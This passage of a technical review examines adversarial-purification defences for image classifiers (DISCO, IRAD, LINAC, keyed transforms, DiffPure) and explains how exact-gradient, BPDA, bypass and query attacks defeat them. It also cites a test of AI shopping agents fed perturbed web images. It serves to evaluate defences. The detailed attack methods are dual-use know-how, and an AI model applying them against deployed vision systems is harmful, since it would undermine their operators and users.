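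IRAD therefore led DISCO by 52 points under BPDA but had no lead under the exact attack. SampleNet's shifts probably explain the lead under BPDA, which treats the resampling step as the identity when computing gradients. If SampleNet moves a reading point one pixel to the right, the output pixel depends mainly on its right-hand neighbour, but BPDA applies the gradient to the pixel at the original position, where a change has much less effect. The identity is a better approximation for DISCO, which reads every colour at the pixel's own position. If so, much of IRAD's 74.32% is due to BPDA's poor approximation of the gradient.

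BPDA results also vary with the classifier, and perhaps with the attack's settings. Ho and Vasconcelos measured about 47% for DISCO with VGG16, more than twice what Cao and colleagues measured with a WideResNet-28-10. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2024) confirmed the higher figure in *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, measuring 47.37% on the full CIFAR-10 test set, also with VGG16.

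Yeh and colleagues also trained DISCO to produce an image one or more steps beyond the clean one, in the direction that makes the classifier more confident of the correct label. Robust accuracy under BPDA rose to 56.34% with one step and 59.94% with three, then fell to 52.31% with seven. They treat the rise as a gain in robustness, but it could also be another effect of the shortcut, since a purifier that overshoots the clean image is less like the identity.

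The most recent known independent test of DISCO is in the May 2025 version of their paper, and it used BPDA. There seems to be no independent test of IRAD from 2025 or 2026, and no independent end-to-end test of either defence, although one would be easy to miss in such a large literature.

IRAD's 71.12% on ImageNet should be treated with caution because it is also a BPDA result. The attack lowered IRAD's accuracy by only one percentage point, from a clean accuracy of 72.14%, but it reduced DISCO, which uses the same kind of encoder and colour network, to 0.34%. Cao and colleagues report the end-to-end attack only for CIFAR-10. Nothing in IRAD's design suggests that it would do much better on larger images, so until someone runs that attack on ImageNet, it is reasonable to expect accuracy near zero.

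### Why the exact attack succeeds completely

An ordinary classifier with no defence scores 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. DISCO adds 1.6 million weights in front of it, and the result, f(g(x)), is a longer network that is still deterministic and differentiable from one end to the other. Its training never included an attack on the whole of it, because DISCO learns from perturbations that PGD computed in advance against a fixed classifier with no purifier. Training for an attacker who knows about g would instead mean to

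minimise over g the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(g(x + δ)), y) ]

The worst δ changes whenever g changes, so the trainer would have to attack the combined network again at every step. This is adversarial training in which only the purifier's weights are updated. It would take a lot of computation and make the purifier specific to one classifier, which removes two of the main reasons for using a purifier. Yeh and colleagues give nearly this objective, with the classifier's weights also trainable, as the general aim of such defences. However, their purifier, too, learns from attacked images computed in advance.

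This explains why accuracy should fall, but a purifier could still weaken perturbations enough for some images to be classified correctly. As with random resizing, however, the attacker is allowed a much larger perturbation than is needed to fool an undefended network. The ordinary 64-pixel food classifier in the resolution study failed at a typical change of about one colour step. If CIFAR-10 networks are as fragile, an attacker who may change each value by 8 steps can succeed even if only about an eighth of the perturbation gets through the purifier. The attacker can also choose patterns that the purifier lets through easily. Some must exist, since a purifier that removed every faint pattern would also remove real detail.

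IRAD gives the attacker a second way in. Write F for the features, u for the reading position and φ for the colour there. When the input changes, the output colour changes at the rate

(∂φ/∂F) · (dF/dx) + (∂φ/∂u) · (dΔ/dx)

The first term is the colour change that altered features cause at a fixed reading point. The second arises because the shift Δ also depends on those features, so a perturbation moves the reading point. An end-to-end attack on IRAD can use both terms, while BPDA with the identity calculates neither.

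The zeros are also more certain than any of the higher figures. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single successful attack can break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Each successful attack also produces an image that anybody can run through the defence to check the result.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

In the row for random resizing, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6.86% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 34.81% when the attacker knew about it and used BPDA. The second figure overstates robustness because BPDA was the weaker attack. An informed attacker can always use the oblivious attack instead, so true robust accuracy can't exceed 6.86%. The same reversal appears on CIFAR-100 (10.25% and 21.03%) and on ImageNet.

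The likely cause is again displacement. Resizing and padding move the picture, so the classifier's gradient is for the moved pixels, and BPDA's identity approximation applies it to the wrong pixels of the original. Each random draw also moves the picture differently. EOT, which differentiates through the actual resizing, had already reduced the accuracy of the same type of defence to 0.0% on ImageNet. Yet ranking defences by the BPDA figures for CIFAR-10 would put random resizing ahead of DISCO.

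Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the perturbation limit doesn't raise the success rate.
- Success stays below 100% even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

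Cao and colleagues don't report an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation, which would be an easy check on IRAD's 71.12% accuracy. Such an attack can replace a photograph of a dog with one of a lorry, so accuracy has to fall to zero. If accuracy stayed high under unbounded BPDA, the attack would be at fault.

These signs apply only to attacks on the complete system. DISCO's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is lower under FGSM (64%) than under PGD (83%), but this is not an example of the first sign, because both attacks were computed without DISCO. The difference shows how well each perturbation withstands a purifier it was not designed for, and gives no information about DISCO's gradients.

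Evaluators can avoid results like the one for random resizing by counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack they try. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another succeeds on images 31 to 60. Accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 70% under the second, but only 40% when both are counted. If the oblivious attack is among those tried, knowing the defence can never appear to make the attacker weaker.

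### Chaining several purifiers

Ho and Vasconcelos propose a stronger version of DISCO that passes the image through K identical copies in sequence. With a VGG16 classifier under the BPDA attack, robust accuracy rose from about 47% with one copy to 52% with two, and levelled off at 57.77% with five. They conclude that this can give the defender an advantage over the attacker, even if the attacker knows K.

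Repeating the purifier K times may weaken an attack, but it also makes the identity a worse approximation, because BPDA now has to replace a product of K Jacobians. We can separate the two effects in the two-pixel example with a milder purifier, which replaces each pixel with 75% of its own value plus 25% of the other's. Each pass leaves the average of the two pixels unchanged and halves their difference. The results below use the same classifier gradient as before, (1, −0.8).

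| Number of stages | True gradient | Rise in loss, BPDA step (ε, −ε) | Rise in loss, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.55, −0.35) | 0.90ε | 0.90ε |
| 5 | (0.128, 0.072) | 0.06ε | 0.20ε |

BPDA finds the best step with one stage, but with five it gets the sign for the second pixel wrong. The cascade makes the attack 4.5 times weaker, but to an evaluator using BPDA it seems 16 times weaker. DISCO is nonlinear and far more complicated, so we can't tell from this example how much of its gain from 47% to 58% is real. The example does show that a gain of this kind would appear under BPDA even if most of it disappeared under exact gradients. One stage of DISCO already has a true score of zero in front of a WideResNet-28-10, and the gain measured with BPDA gives little reason to think that five stages would withstand the attack.

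Ho and Vasconcelos also suggest choosing K at random for each image. In their tests, perturbations computed for two stages left 52% accuracy against a two-stage defence, 55.3% against one stage and 59.8% against three. The mismatch added only 3 to 8 points of accuracy, and the perturbations still worked on at least 40% of the images. An attacker who knows the range of K can do better by averaging the gradients for all possible values. With five values, computing the exact average takes five gradient computations per step.

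### The argument from memory

The other argument for cascades concerns the attacker's costs. To compute a gradient, software normally stores the intermediate results of every layer. Ho and Vasconcelos estimate the memory needed per image from the number of weights, N_d for one DISCO stage and N_c for the classifier:

- training the defence: O(N_d)
- an oblivious attack: O(N_c)
- an end-to-end attack on K stages: O(N_c + K·N_d)

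The defender trains one stage and reuses it, but the attacker has to differentiate through all K stages, so the ratio of attack compute to defence compute grows as O(K + N_c/N_d).

Memory use does grow, but the amount is small in absolute terms. DISCO's encoder has thirty convolutional layers with 64 features per pixel, so it stores about 32 × 32 × 64 × 30 ≈ 2 million numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, or 8 megabytes at four bytes each. Five encoders need about 40 megabytes. The colour networks add to this, but one graphics card still has enough memory for many images at once.

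An attacker can also avoid most of the growth by checkpointing, which trades memory for computing time:

1. Run the image through all the stages, saving only the input to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the last stage's output.
3. Run the last stage again from its saved input, this time keeping its intermediate results, and carry the gradient back through it.
4. Discard those results and do the same for the stage before, until the gradient reaches the original image.

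The gradient is exact, and memory has to hold only one stage's intermediate activations at a time. Each step requires roughly one extra forward pass.

Researchers already use this technique against purifiers that are much longer and harder to handle than five stages of DISCO. *ADBM* (2024) describes a checkpointed attack on DiffPure, which runs a network dozens of times per image. The attack combines the full gradient with many PGD steps and many random draws. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) turns the approach into a general tool for purifiers with many random steps. It argues that without exact gradients, high robust accuracy may reflect the limits of the evaluation.

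Such attacks have been dismissed too early before. PixelDefend, a 2018 paper that proposed purifying images with a generative model, set aside end-to-end attacks because they required too much computation and because the gradients vanished during backpropagation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to approximate the gradients and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%. A successful BPDA attack can therefore be enough to show that a defence fails.

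Yeh and colleagues still see value in making attacks computationally demanding, and they deliberately complicated one of their purifiers to slow adaptive attacks. Added complexity also slows the defence. In Ho and Vasconcelos's measurements, five stages of DISCO took 48 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 11, and 251 per ImageNet image instead of 27. The operator incurs this delay on every image, attacked or not, whereas the attacker spends extra computation only on the images worth attacking.

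### Attacks on the implicit function itself

Work on super-resolution suggests that a perturbation fitted to the pixel grid can keep its effect at other positions, even though the implicit function reads colours from a continuous image. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) attacked three enlargement methods based on LIIF in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*.

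Earlier attacks on super-resolution assume a fixed enlargement factor, and repeating them for the many factors that LIIF allows takes too much time and memory. Huang and colleagues instead compute the perturbation from a limited set of points on the continuous image. They add a coordinate-dependent loss to help the perturbation transfer to other LIIF-based networks. The attack is designed to work at any scale, leaving the small input image looking unchanged but badly degrading the enlarged one.

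A plausible reason is that the perturbation corrupts the encoder's features, which LIIF uses to compute every colour. If so, moving the sampling points, as SampleNet does, would not avoid the damage. The encoder is also a known weak point, because DISCO and IRAD base theirs on EDSR, which severely amplified perturbations in the 2019 attacks on super-resolution.

This evidence about the defences is indirect, because Huang and colleagues aimed to degrade an image rather than change a classifier's label, and the models they attacked were trained only to enlarge images, without any attacked examples. Their results still count against the idea that a continuous representation is inherently robust.

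### What a convincing test requires

DISCO and IRAD failed against a standard attack tool when it was applied to the right target. Surviving it would not have been enough to show that they were robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they examined, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tuned to each defence.

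An attack on a resampling defence would naturally start with the exact gradient through every stage, using BPDA only for steps that have no usable gradient. If a step is random, the evaluator also needs enough random samples to compute the attack and to check the result. According to MEFA's evaluation guidance, testing many candidate images with too few repeats distorts the estimated success rate.

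Croce and colleagues compared defences that adapt at test time with fixed ones and found that none of the adaptive defences gave a significant improvement. Some made the underlying classifier less robust while using more computation. A purifier in front of an adversarially trained network could do the same. DISCO raised the robust accuracy of one such network on ImageNet from 35% to 51%, but only against an oblivious attack, which does not take the purifier into account. Testing whether DISCO helps requires attacking the purifier and network together and checking whether accuracy stays above the network's original 35%.

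Athalye and colleagues also advise that claims about a defence should state the dataset, the perturbation limit and what the attacker knows, so that others can test them. If the inventors change the defence after an evaluation, they need to test the new version with a new adaptive attack, much as a model needs a final test on data that nobody used to build it.

### How far adversarial training has come

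RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the attack aimed at the whole network. Cao and colleagues reproduce entries up to 2023. The best adversarially trained network among them, a variant of WideResNet-70-16, has a clean accuracy of 93.27% and a robust accuracy of 71.07%. Another entry is listed at 71.28% but ranked among networks at about 64%, presumably because a stronger attack had since lowered its score. Newer networks have had three years to improve, so the current record is probably higher.

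The fairest comparison with DISCO and IRAD is a WideResNet-28-10, the type of classifier behind them in the main tests.

| System with a WideResNet-28-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, end-to-end AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, DISCO | 89.25% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, IRAD | 91.70% | 0% |
| Best adversarially trained entry, 2023 | 92.44% | 67.31% |

The adversarially trained network scores higher on both measures, so clean accuracy is not a reason to prefer the purifiers here. Their remaining advantages are that they don't require retraining the classifier and that they do better against an attacker who doesn't know about them.

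### When the attacker really does not know

Chen and Lu treat the non-adaptive attack as the practical setting, which is reasonable in some cases. An attacker may have published perturbed images before the operator installed the purifier, and can't adapt those images afterwards. Another may compute one perturbation on a popular public classifier, spread it widely, and not care about the few systems that filter it out. The robust accuracies of 86% and 90% are relevant in such cases, though an attack such as MI-FGSM lowers both, especially DISCO's.

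Operators can rely less on secrecy when an attacker targets a particular system. Athalye and colleagues argue that a compelling threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can query the system. The code for both DISCO and IRAD is public. Even if an operator trained a private version, an attacker could build a similar one, since DISCO needs only a few thousand pairs of images and works with many classifiers. It is an open question whether perturbations computed through such a copy would also defeat the private version, but the operator has no good reason to assume they wouldn't.

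*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests AI shopping agents against a content provider who places perturbed images on a web page. The perturbations were large enough for people to notice. The agents were much less accurate when the provider knew which filter they applied. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against a provider who didn't know about the filter and 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The samples were small, with margins of roughly ten points on the higher figures, but both drops were much larger. The informed provider used two standard techniques, BPDA for the compression and averaging over two draws for the noise.

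## Fitting a network to each image under a secret seed

DISCO and IRAD each train one implicit function and use it for every picture. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) introduced LINAC (Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding), a defence that fits a new small network to each picture, starting from a random seed that the operator keeps secret. An attacker without the seed can't run the defence, and so can't use the end-to-end attack that reduced DISCO and IRAD to 0%.

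### From pixels to activations

The small network, Φ, takes a pixel's position and returns a colour. It has five hidden layers of 256 units. LINAC classifies an image in four steps.

1. The secret seed starts a random number generator, which sets the initial weights of Φ and the order in which the fitting visits the pixels. Both are the same for every image.
2. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the sum over all pixels p of ‖Φ(p) − x(p)‖², where x(p) is the pixel's true colour. It uses 32 pixels at a time and passes through the image ten times, which makes 320 steps for a CIFAR-10 picture.
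3. It runs the fitted network at every pixel position and records the 256 outputs of the middle hidden layer. The result is a stack of 256 channels, each 32 × 32.
4. A classifier trained on such stacks returns the label.

Step 3 works only because every fit starts from the same weights. Hidden units have no fixed functions, so two networks with different starting weights could reproduce the same image while unit 17 serves unrelated functions in each. A classifier could then learn nothing from channel 17. Starting from the same weights and keeping the fit short apparently keeps each unit's function similar enough across images.

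LINAC, like DISCO, evaluates its continuous image only at the pixel positions. However, it needs its own classifier, which DISCO does not, because no existing network accepts the channels LINAC produces.

### What the encoding loses and costs

Φ has about 270,000 weights and a CIFAR-10 image only 3,072 colour values, so the network has enough capacity to store the picture. The fit loses information mainly because training stops early. Rusu and colleagues report an average squared error equivalent to roughly 8 colour steps out of 255 per value, about the size of the perturbations they tested. In some pictures of the error, a person could still recognise the object, probably because the fit had missed its fine detail.

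Clean accuracy is 93.08%. A version that makes 100 passes and gives the classifier the final colours instead of the middle layer reaches 96.91%, about the level of an undefended network, but has no robustness.

Rusu and colleagues also varied the number of passes. They tested each version with PGD perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. The L2 limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes in colour values, which are scaled from 0 to 1.

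| Passes through the image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞ limit 8/255 | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.74% | 49.01% | 70.65% |
| 10 (LINAC) | 93.08% | 44.06% | 74.19% |
| 20 | 95.41% | 38.56% | 76.28% |
| 50 | 95.87% | 35.90% | 78.06% |

Losing detail helps against the L∞ attack, but against the L2 attack it mostly just lowers clean accuracy. Robust accuracy under the L2 attack stays at about 80% of clean accuracy in every row. The chosen design may not be the best, since a version of Φ with three hidden layers did better on all three measures (95.21%, 44.57% and 80.40%).

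Fitting Φ takes about as much computation as running the classifier, a large WideResNet-70-16, so LINAC roughly doubles the computation needed for both training and use. The computation for fitting grows with the number of pixels, and the paper leaves larger images to future work.

### Attacks without the seed

The attacker in these tests knows the algorithm, the training data and every weight of the classifier. The attacker doesn't know the seed and can't see the live system's answers. Every attack therefore computes its perturbation on a substitute and hopes that it transfers. Rusu and colleagues tried several:

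- an ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones
- ten copies of LINAC, trained with seeds of the attacker's choosing
- ten copies that output reconstructed colours, which makes BPDA possible
- a learned bypass, described below.

The table gives LINAC's robust accuracy. For "All four", an image counts as robust only if LINAC classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Multi-target PGD aims at the wrong classes in turn.

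| Substitute | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Multi-target PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Square, 8/255 | All four, 8/255 | All four, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.77% | 84.57% | 85.99% | 85.12% | 81.91% | 86.06% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 80.42% | 72.96% | 60.97% | 65.69% | 54.97% | 79.42% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 70.29% | 56.08% | 44.06% | 52.66% | 39.20% | 71.92% |
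| Ten copies, other seeds | 84.00% | 85.70% | 87.32% | 75.91% | 75.64% | 83.48% |
| Ten reconstructing copies | 59.40% | 55.37% | 56.00% | 69.14% | 51.17% | 71.89% |
| All 23 networks above | 41.18% | 47.91% | 41.22% | 49.76% | 37.04% | 68.41% |
| Learned bypass | 68.34% | 46.75% | 44.05% | 48.59% | 35.32% | 61.23% |

An evaluator who stopped after the first row would have reported 82%. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, was often the weakest attack here. It stops modifying an image once it has fooled the substitute, so many of its perturbations are probably too weak to fool the real system.

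Attacks computed on copies with other seeds did surprisingly little damage, and Square, which uses no gradients, did more damage than PGD. Stronger results from a gradient-free attack are one of the warning signs from the previous section, and they suggest that gradients through the fitting are of little help in finding effective perturbations.

The paper concludes that robust accuracy at 8/255 was over 35%, which is too high even on its own evidence. The 37.04% and 35.32% figures come from different attacks. An attacker can use both, so accuracy against the two combined can't exceed 35.32% and is probably well below it.

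The higher L2 figures don't necessarily mean that LINAC defends better against L2 attacks. The L2 limit of 0.5 is much tighter than the limit of 8/255 per value, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 1.74.

### Learning a way around the transformation

The bypass is the paper's most useful contribution to attacks. Rusu and colleagues call the method Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA), and it makes no attempt to find the seed or reproduce the hidden transformation t. The attacker freezes the classifier f and trains a small new front end h on ordinary labelled images:

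minimise over the weights of h the average of L( f(h(x)), y )

Against LINAC, h was a single layer of 3 × 3 filters that turned three colour channels into 256. The bypassed classifier f(h(x)) scored 95.35% on clean test images, two percentage points more than LINAC itself. PGD reduced this accuracy to 0%, and the attack on LINAC used the resulting perturbations.

So anyone with the weights can use the classifier without the seed and get better accuracy than its owner does. The secret seed protects only the difference between h and t, which makes some of the perturbations fail on the real system.

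PBA worked completely against an older defence. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) trained classifiers on images scrambled with a secret key. One version cuts the image into blocks and shuffles the values inside every block in the same secret order. A 4 × 4 colour block holds 48 values, which allows about 10⁶¹ orders. They reported high accuracy even under adaptive attacks, and their best version, which encrypts pixel values, reached 91.48% under PGD at 8/255.

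Rusu and colleagues rebuilt the shuffling version and trained a bypass consisting of one linear layer. Robust accuracy fell to 0% under both limits. Attacks transferred from a single adversarially trained network had left robust accuracy at 21% at 8/255 and 69% under the L2 limit, so without PBA the defence would still have seemed fairly effective.

A shuffle is linear, so a linear layer can represent it exactly, however many keys are possible. LINAC's fitting is nonlinear and changes with every image, which is presumably why one layer of filters copies it less well. An attacker could use more layers, though, or more than one bypass. Using ten reconstructing copies instead of one cut accuracy from about 63% to 51%. The paper doesn't report an attack with ten different bypasses, which would be an obvious next step.

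### How far the seed resembles a cryptographic key

The seed is a 64-bit number, so it has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take over 580,000 years. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random seeds on the defended classifier, using 100 test images for each. Accuracy averaged about 30% and never exceeded 57%, compared with 93% for the correct seed.

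By these figures, an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the seed if the operator picks it well. The paper's own seed would have been easy to find. According to the appendix, which prints it, the seed was the first number drawn from a standard generator started at 42, a value programmers use very often. This is harmless in a research paper, but a real operator would have to draw a new seed from a proper source of randomness.

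Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep a small secret, as encryption does. They say the secret should generally be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker who can query the system should be unable to extract information about it.

LINAC's seed is harder to replace than a website's encryption key, which can be changed in seconds. A new seed changes what every channel represents, so the operator has to train the classifier again, which took 1,000 passes through the training set in the paper.

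The other property is untested, because the threat model forbids queries. Modern ciphers must withstand attackers who choose messages and see them encrypted. Most deployed classifiers face similar attackers, since they are built to answer queries. AprilPyone and Kiya suggest self-driving cars and online vision services as uses for their own keyed defence, and in both an attacker could submit pictures and observe the result.

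LINAC also reveals more than a cipher does, because the attacker has a classifier trained on the secret transformation's output, and PBA exploits this access. Wrong seeds are still of some use, since they give 30% accuracy, three times the rate from guessing among ten classes.

### Queries and leaked keys

An attacker can defeat a keyed defence by querying it, without learning the key. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tested a transformer trained on block-shuffled CIFAR-10 images against perturbations of up to 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 93.78% against a gradient attack made without the key, but 0.43% against Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs. The undefended network's accuracy under Square Attack was slightly higher, at 0.85%.

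The Square column for LINAC doesn't measure this threat, because those queries all went to substitutes. LINAC's lossy encoding might offer some resistance to an attacker who queries the real system, but the result for shuffling gives little reason to assume it does.

Iijima and colleagues responded by training four transformers with four different keys and averaging the outputs of three or four of them, chosen at random for each query. Robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack rose to 76.29%. This is probably another case of randomness disrupting an attack that doesn't account for it. Four networks give only five possible selections, so an attacker could repeat each query a few times and average the outputs. The result would be close to the output of an ensemble of all four, whose robust accuracy was 1.54%.

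Their experiment also shows the effect of leaked keys most clearly. Accuracy under the gradient attack was 98.22% with no key leaked, 95.65% with one, 27.86% with two and 0.26% with all four.

An attacker who learned LINAC's secret seed could compute the transformation exactly and attack the real system with BPDA or with gradients through the fitting steps. The paper includes no such test, although the code, weights and seed are all public.

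### Fitted networks with no secret

*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (Shor, Fetaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. Its system shares one coordinate network across a dataset and fits 512 extra numbers to each image, which the classifier takes as input. The system has no key, so an attacker can differentiate through the ten fitting steps.

With perturbations limited to 32/256, accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.6% to 80.3% under PGD that differentiates through all ten fitting steps, to 69.8% under a variant that handles the steps in short segments, and to 44% under AutoAttack. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 5%. Shor and colleagues argue that the fitting captures broad structure first and misses faint, fine patterns, so the gradient shrinks as it passes back to the pixels. Harmful perturbations still exist,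 but ordinary gradient attacks have trouble finding them.

They also report that BPDA cut MNIST accuracy to 9.5% at a limit of 4/256. That looks too low, because accuracy barely changed between 4/256 and 32/256, and an MNIST classifier in *Evasion Attacks* kept 32% accuracy under PGD at nearly ten times the 4/256 limit. It is also unclear what BPDA's identity function means when 784 pixels go in and 512 numbers come out. A run with no perturbation would show whether the attack or a fault in the pipeline caused the drop. The Fashion-MNIST result supports their conclusion even without the MNIST figure.

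Shor and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds to classify an image and 150 seconds to attack it. The attack takes 100 steps, so each step takes about as long as one classification. The computing time is therefore less of an obstacle to the attacker than the total suggests.

### Secrets in newer defences

Researchers still propose defences with fixed secrets. *SPRINT* (2025) uses one to identify which image generator made a picture. Its security claims hold only while the secret stays unknown, and the attacker it considers can't query the deployed detector. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) hides a string of bits in a detector of attacked images. The adaptive attacker it considers treats the unknown bits as random and accounts for many possible values, much as EOT does for random resizing.

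Neither work tests LINAC, and there seems to be no independent attack on it through 2026. The only evidence for its robustness is therefore its inventors' own evaluation, which was unusually thorough, though they explicitly stated that they claimed no robustness for the classifier. Even at face value, the result is weak. LINAC keeps at most 35% accuracy at 8/255 against an attacker who lacks the seed and can't query the system, while the best adversarially trained network of 2023 keeps 71%, with similar clean accuracy and without hiding anything from the attacker.

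## Combining resampling with diffusion purification

IRAD fails completely against an end-to-end attack because it is deterministic and the attacker can differentiate through it. Cao and colleagues tried to fix this by placing a shortened version of DiffPure, a random purifier, in front of IRAD. They report 74% robust accuracy for the pair on CIFAR-10, although neither part exceeds 8% alone.

### How DiffPure works

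A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean attacked images. DiffPure first mixes Gaussian noise z into the attacked image x′:

x(t) = √α(t) · x′ + √(1 − α(t)) · z

As t rises from 0 to 1, α falls from 1 to nearly 0, and the picture turns into pure noise. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops adding noise at t = 0.1 and returns to t = 0 in 100 steps. At each step, the network estimates how to change the noisy picture to make it more probable. The program then makes a small change in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. After the last step, an ordinary classifier labels the result.

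The number of diffusion steps sets the amount of noise. With the usual schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 colour levels out of 255 after 20 diffusion steps, 18 after 40 and 43 after 100. The perturbation changes each colour value by at most 8 levels.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never widens the gap between the distributions of clean and attacked images. This supports the idea that noise obscures perturbations, but it does not show how much noise is enough. They also derive an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound is the size of the perturbation plus terms that grow with the noise, so it reflects the damage from purification but not the benefit, and it is lowest when the purifier does nothing.

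The noise added during diffusion purification hides the perturbation at any single pixel but not across the whole image. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 colour levels, the perturbation's total length is 8 × √3,072 ≈ 443 levels. The noisy versions of the clean and attacked images then form two clouds, whose centres are about 45 standard deviations of the noise apart after 20 diffusion steps and still about 10 apart after 100. The denoising network therefore has to discard the perturbation, and an informed attacker can look for one that the network keeps.

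More diffusion steps also remove more of the image. Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy falls steadily as the noise increases, while robust accuracy first rises and then falls. Running time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Cao and colleagues report that DiffPure takes about five seconds per ImageNet image.

Nie and colleagues measured 89.02% clean accuracy for DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 70.64%, about five points higher than that of the best WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained without extra data. Against stAdv, the attack that displaces pixels, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 had 55.0% robust accuracy, compared with 4.8% for a network adversarially trained on L∞ perturbations.

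### A short pass followed by IRAD

The combination adds less noise than full DiffPure, denoises the image, and passes the result to IRAD, where SampleNet chooses the sampling positions as usual. The table gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy and time per image on CIFAR-10. Cao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on each complete system with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Diffusion steps | DiffPure alone | Time | DiffPure, then IRAD | Time |
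|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (IRAD only) | – | – | 91.70% / 0% | 0.68 ms |
| 20 | 93.66% / 8.01% | 27.25 ms | 93.42% / 74.05% | 27.70 ms |
| 25 | 93.55% / 18.28% | 31.93 ms | 91.42% / 77.71% | 32.41 ms |
| 30 | 92.85% / 36.28% | 37.62 ms | 92.33% / 82.85% | 38.37 ms |
| 35 | 93.50% / 48.75% | 44.18 ms | 89.14% / 84.57% | 44.86 ms |
| 40 | 93.71% / 59.42% | 51.78 ms | 90.57% / 86.00% | 52.33 ms |
| 100 | 89.73% / 75.12% | 132.80 ms | – | – |

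With 20 diffusion steps, the pair nearly matches the robust accuracy of full DiffPure in about a fifth of the time, and its clean accuracy is 3.7 points higher. With 40 steps, its robust accuracy is 11 points higher than full DiffPure's, and it runs 2.5 times faster. IRAD adds less than a millisecond, so the time saved comes entirely from running fewer diffusion steps.

Because DiffPure is slow to attack, Cao and colleagues compared step counts on only 350 test images, which gives a result of 74% a 95% margin of error of about ±4.6 percentage points. 350 images are too few to distinguish 74.05% from 75.12%, and the uneven clean accuracies in the fourth column are probably sampling noise too. The rise from 8% to 74% is far too large to be sampling noise, so any error in it must come from the attack.

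### What the attack may have missed

Cao and colleagues say only that they used AutoAttack on the whole process. They don't state whether the attack averaged over the diffusion noise, which version of AutoAttack they ran, or how they computed gradients through the diffusion steps, all of which strongly affect the result.

Nie and colleagues ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and the version for random defences, averaged gradients over 20 draws, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. To save memory, they used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every intermediate image. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They checked it on a simple example with a known answer, where the error shrank as the solver's steps became smaller. Making the steps ten times smaller barely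 changed DiffPure's robust accuracy.

These checks did not reveal the problem. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process. It adds the same total noise but removes it in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The surrogate's gradient is approximate, yet it produced a much stronger attack. The table gives results for the full DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. "Averaged" means the attacker averaged gradients over several draws of the noise (EOT).

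| Attack | Gradient through DiffPure | Robust accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | None | 89.58% | Nie and colleagues |
| BPDA, averaged | Identity | 81.45% | Lee and Kim |
| AutoAttack | Not stated | 75.12% | Cao and colleagues |
| PGD, averaged | Adjoint | 74.38% | Lee and Kim |
| AutoAttack, averaged | Adjoint | 70.64% | Nie and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.60% | Lee and Kim |
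| PGD, averaged | Surrogate | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |

Lee and Kim used 200 PGD iterations, 20 draws per iteration and 512 images. They recommend this attack over AutoAttack for diffusion purifiers.

So the attack that gave 74.05% for the combination overstates the robustness of the full DiffPure, a closely related defence, by at least 28 points. The same amount can't simply be subtracted from the combination's score, because an attack may fail by different amounts on different systems, but 74.05% is only an upper bound.

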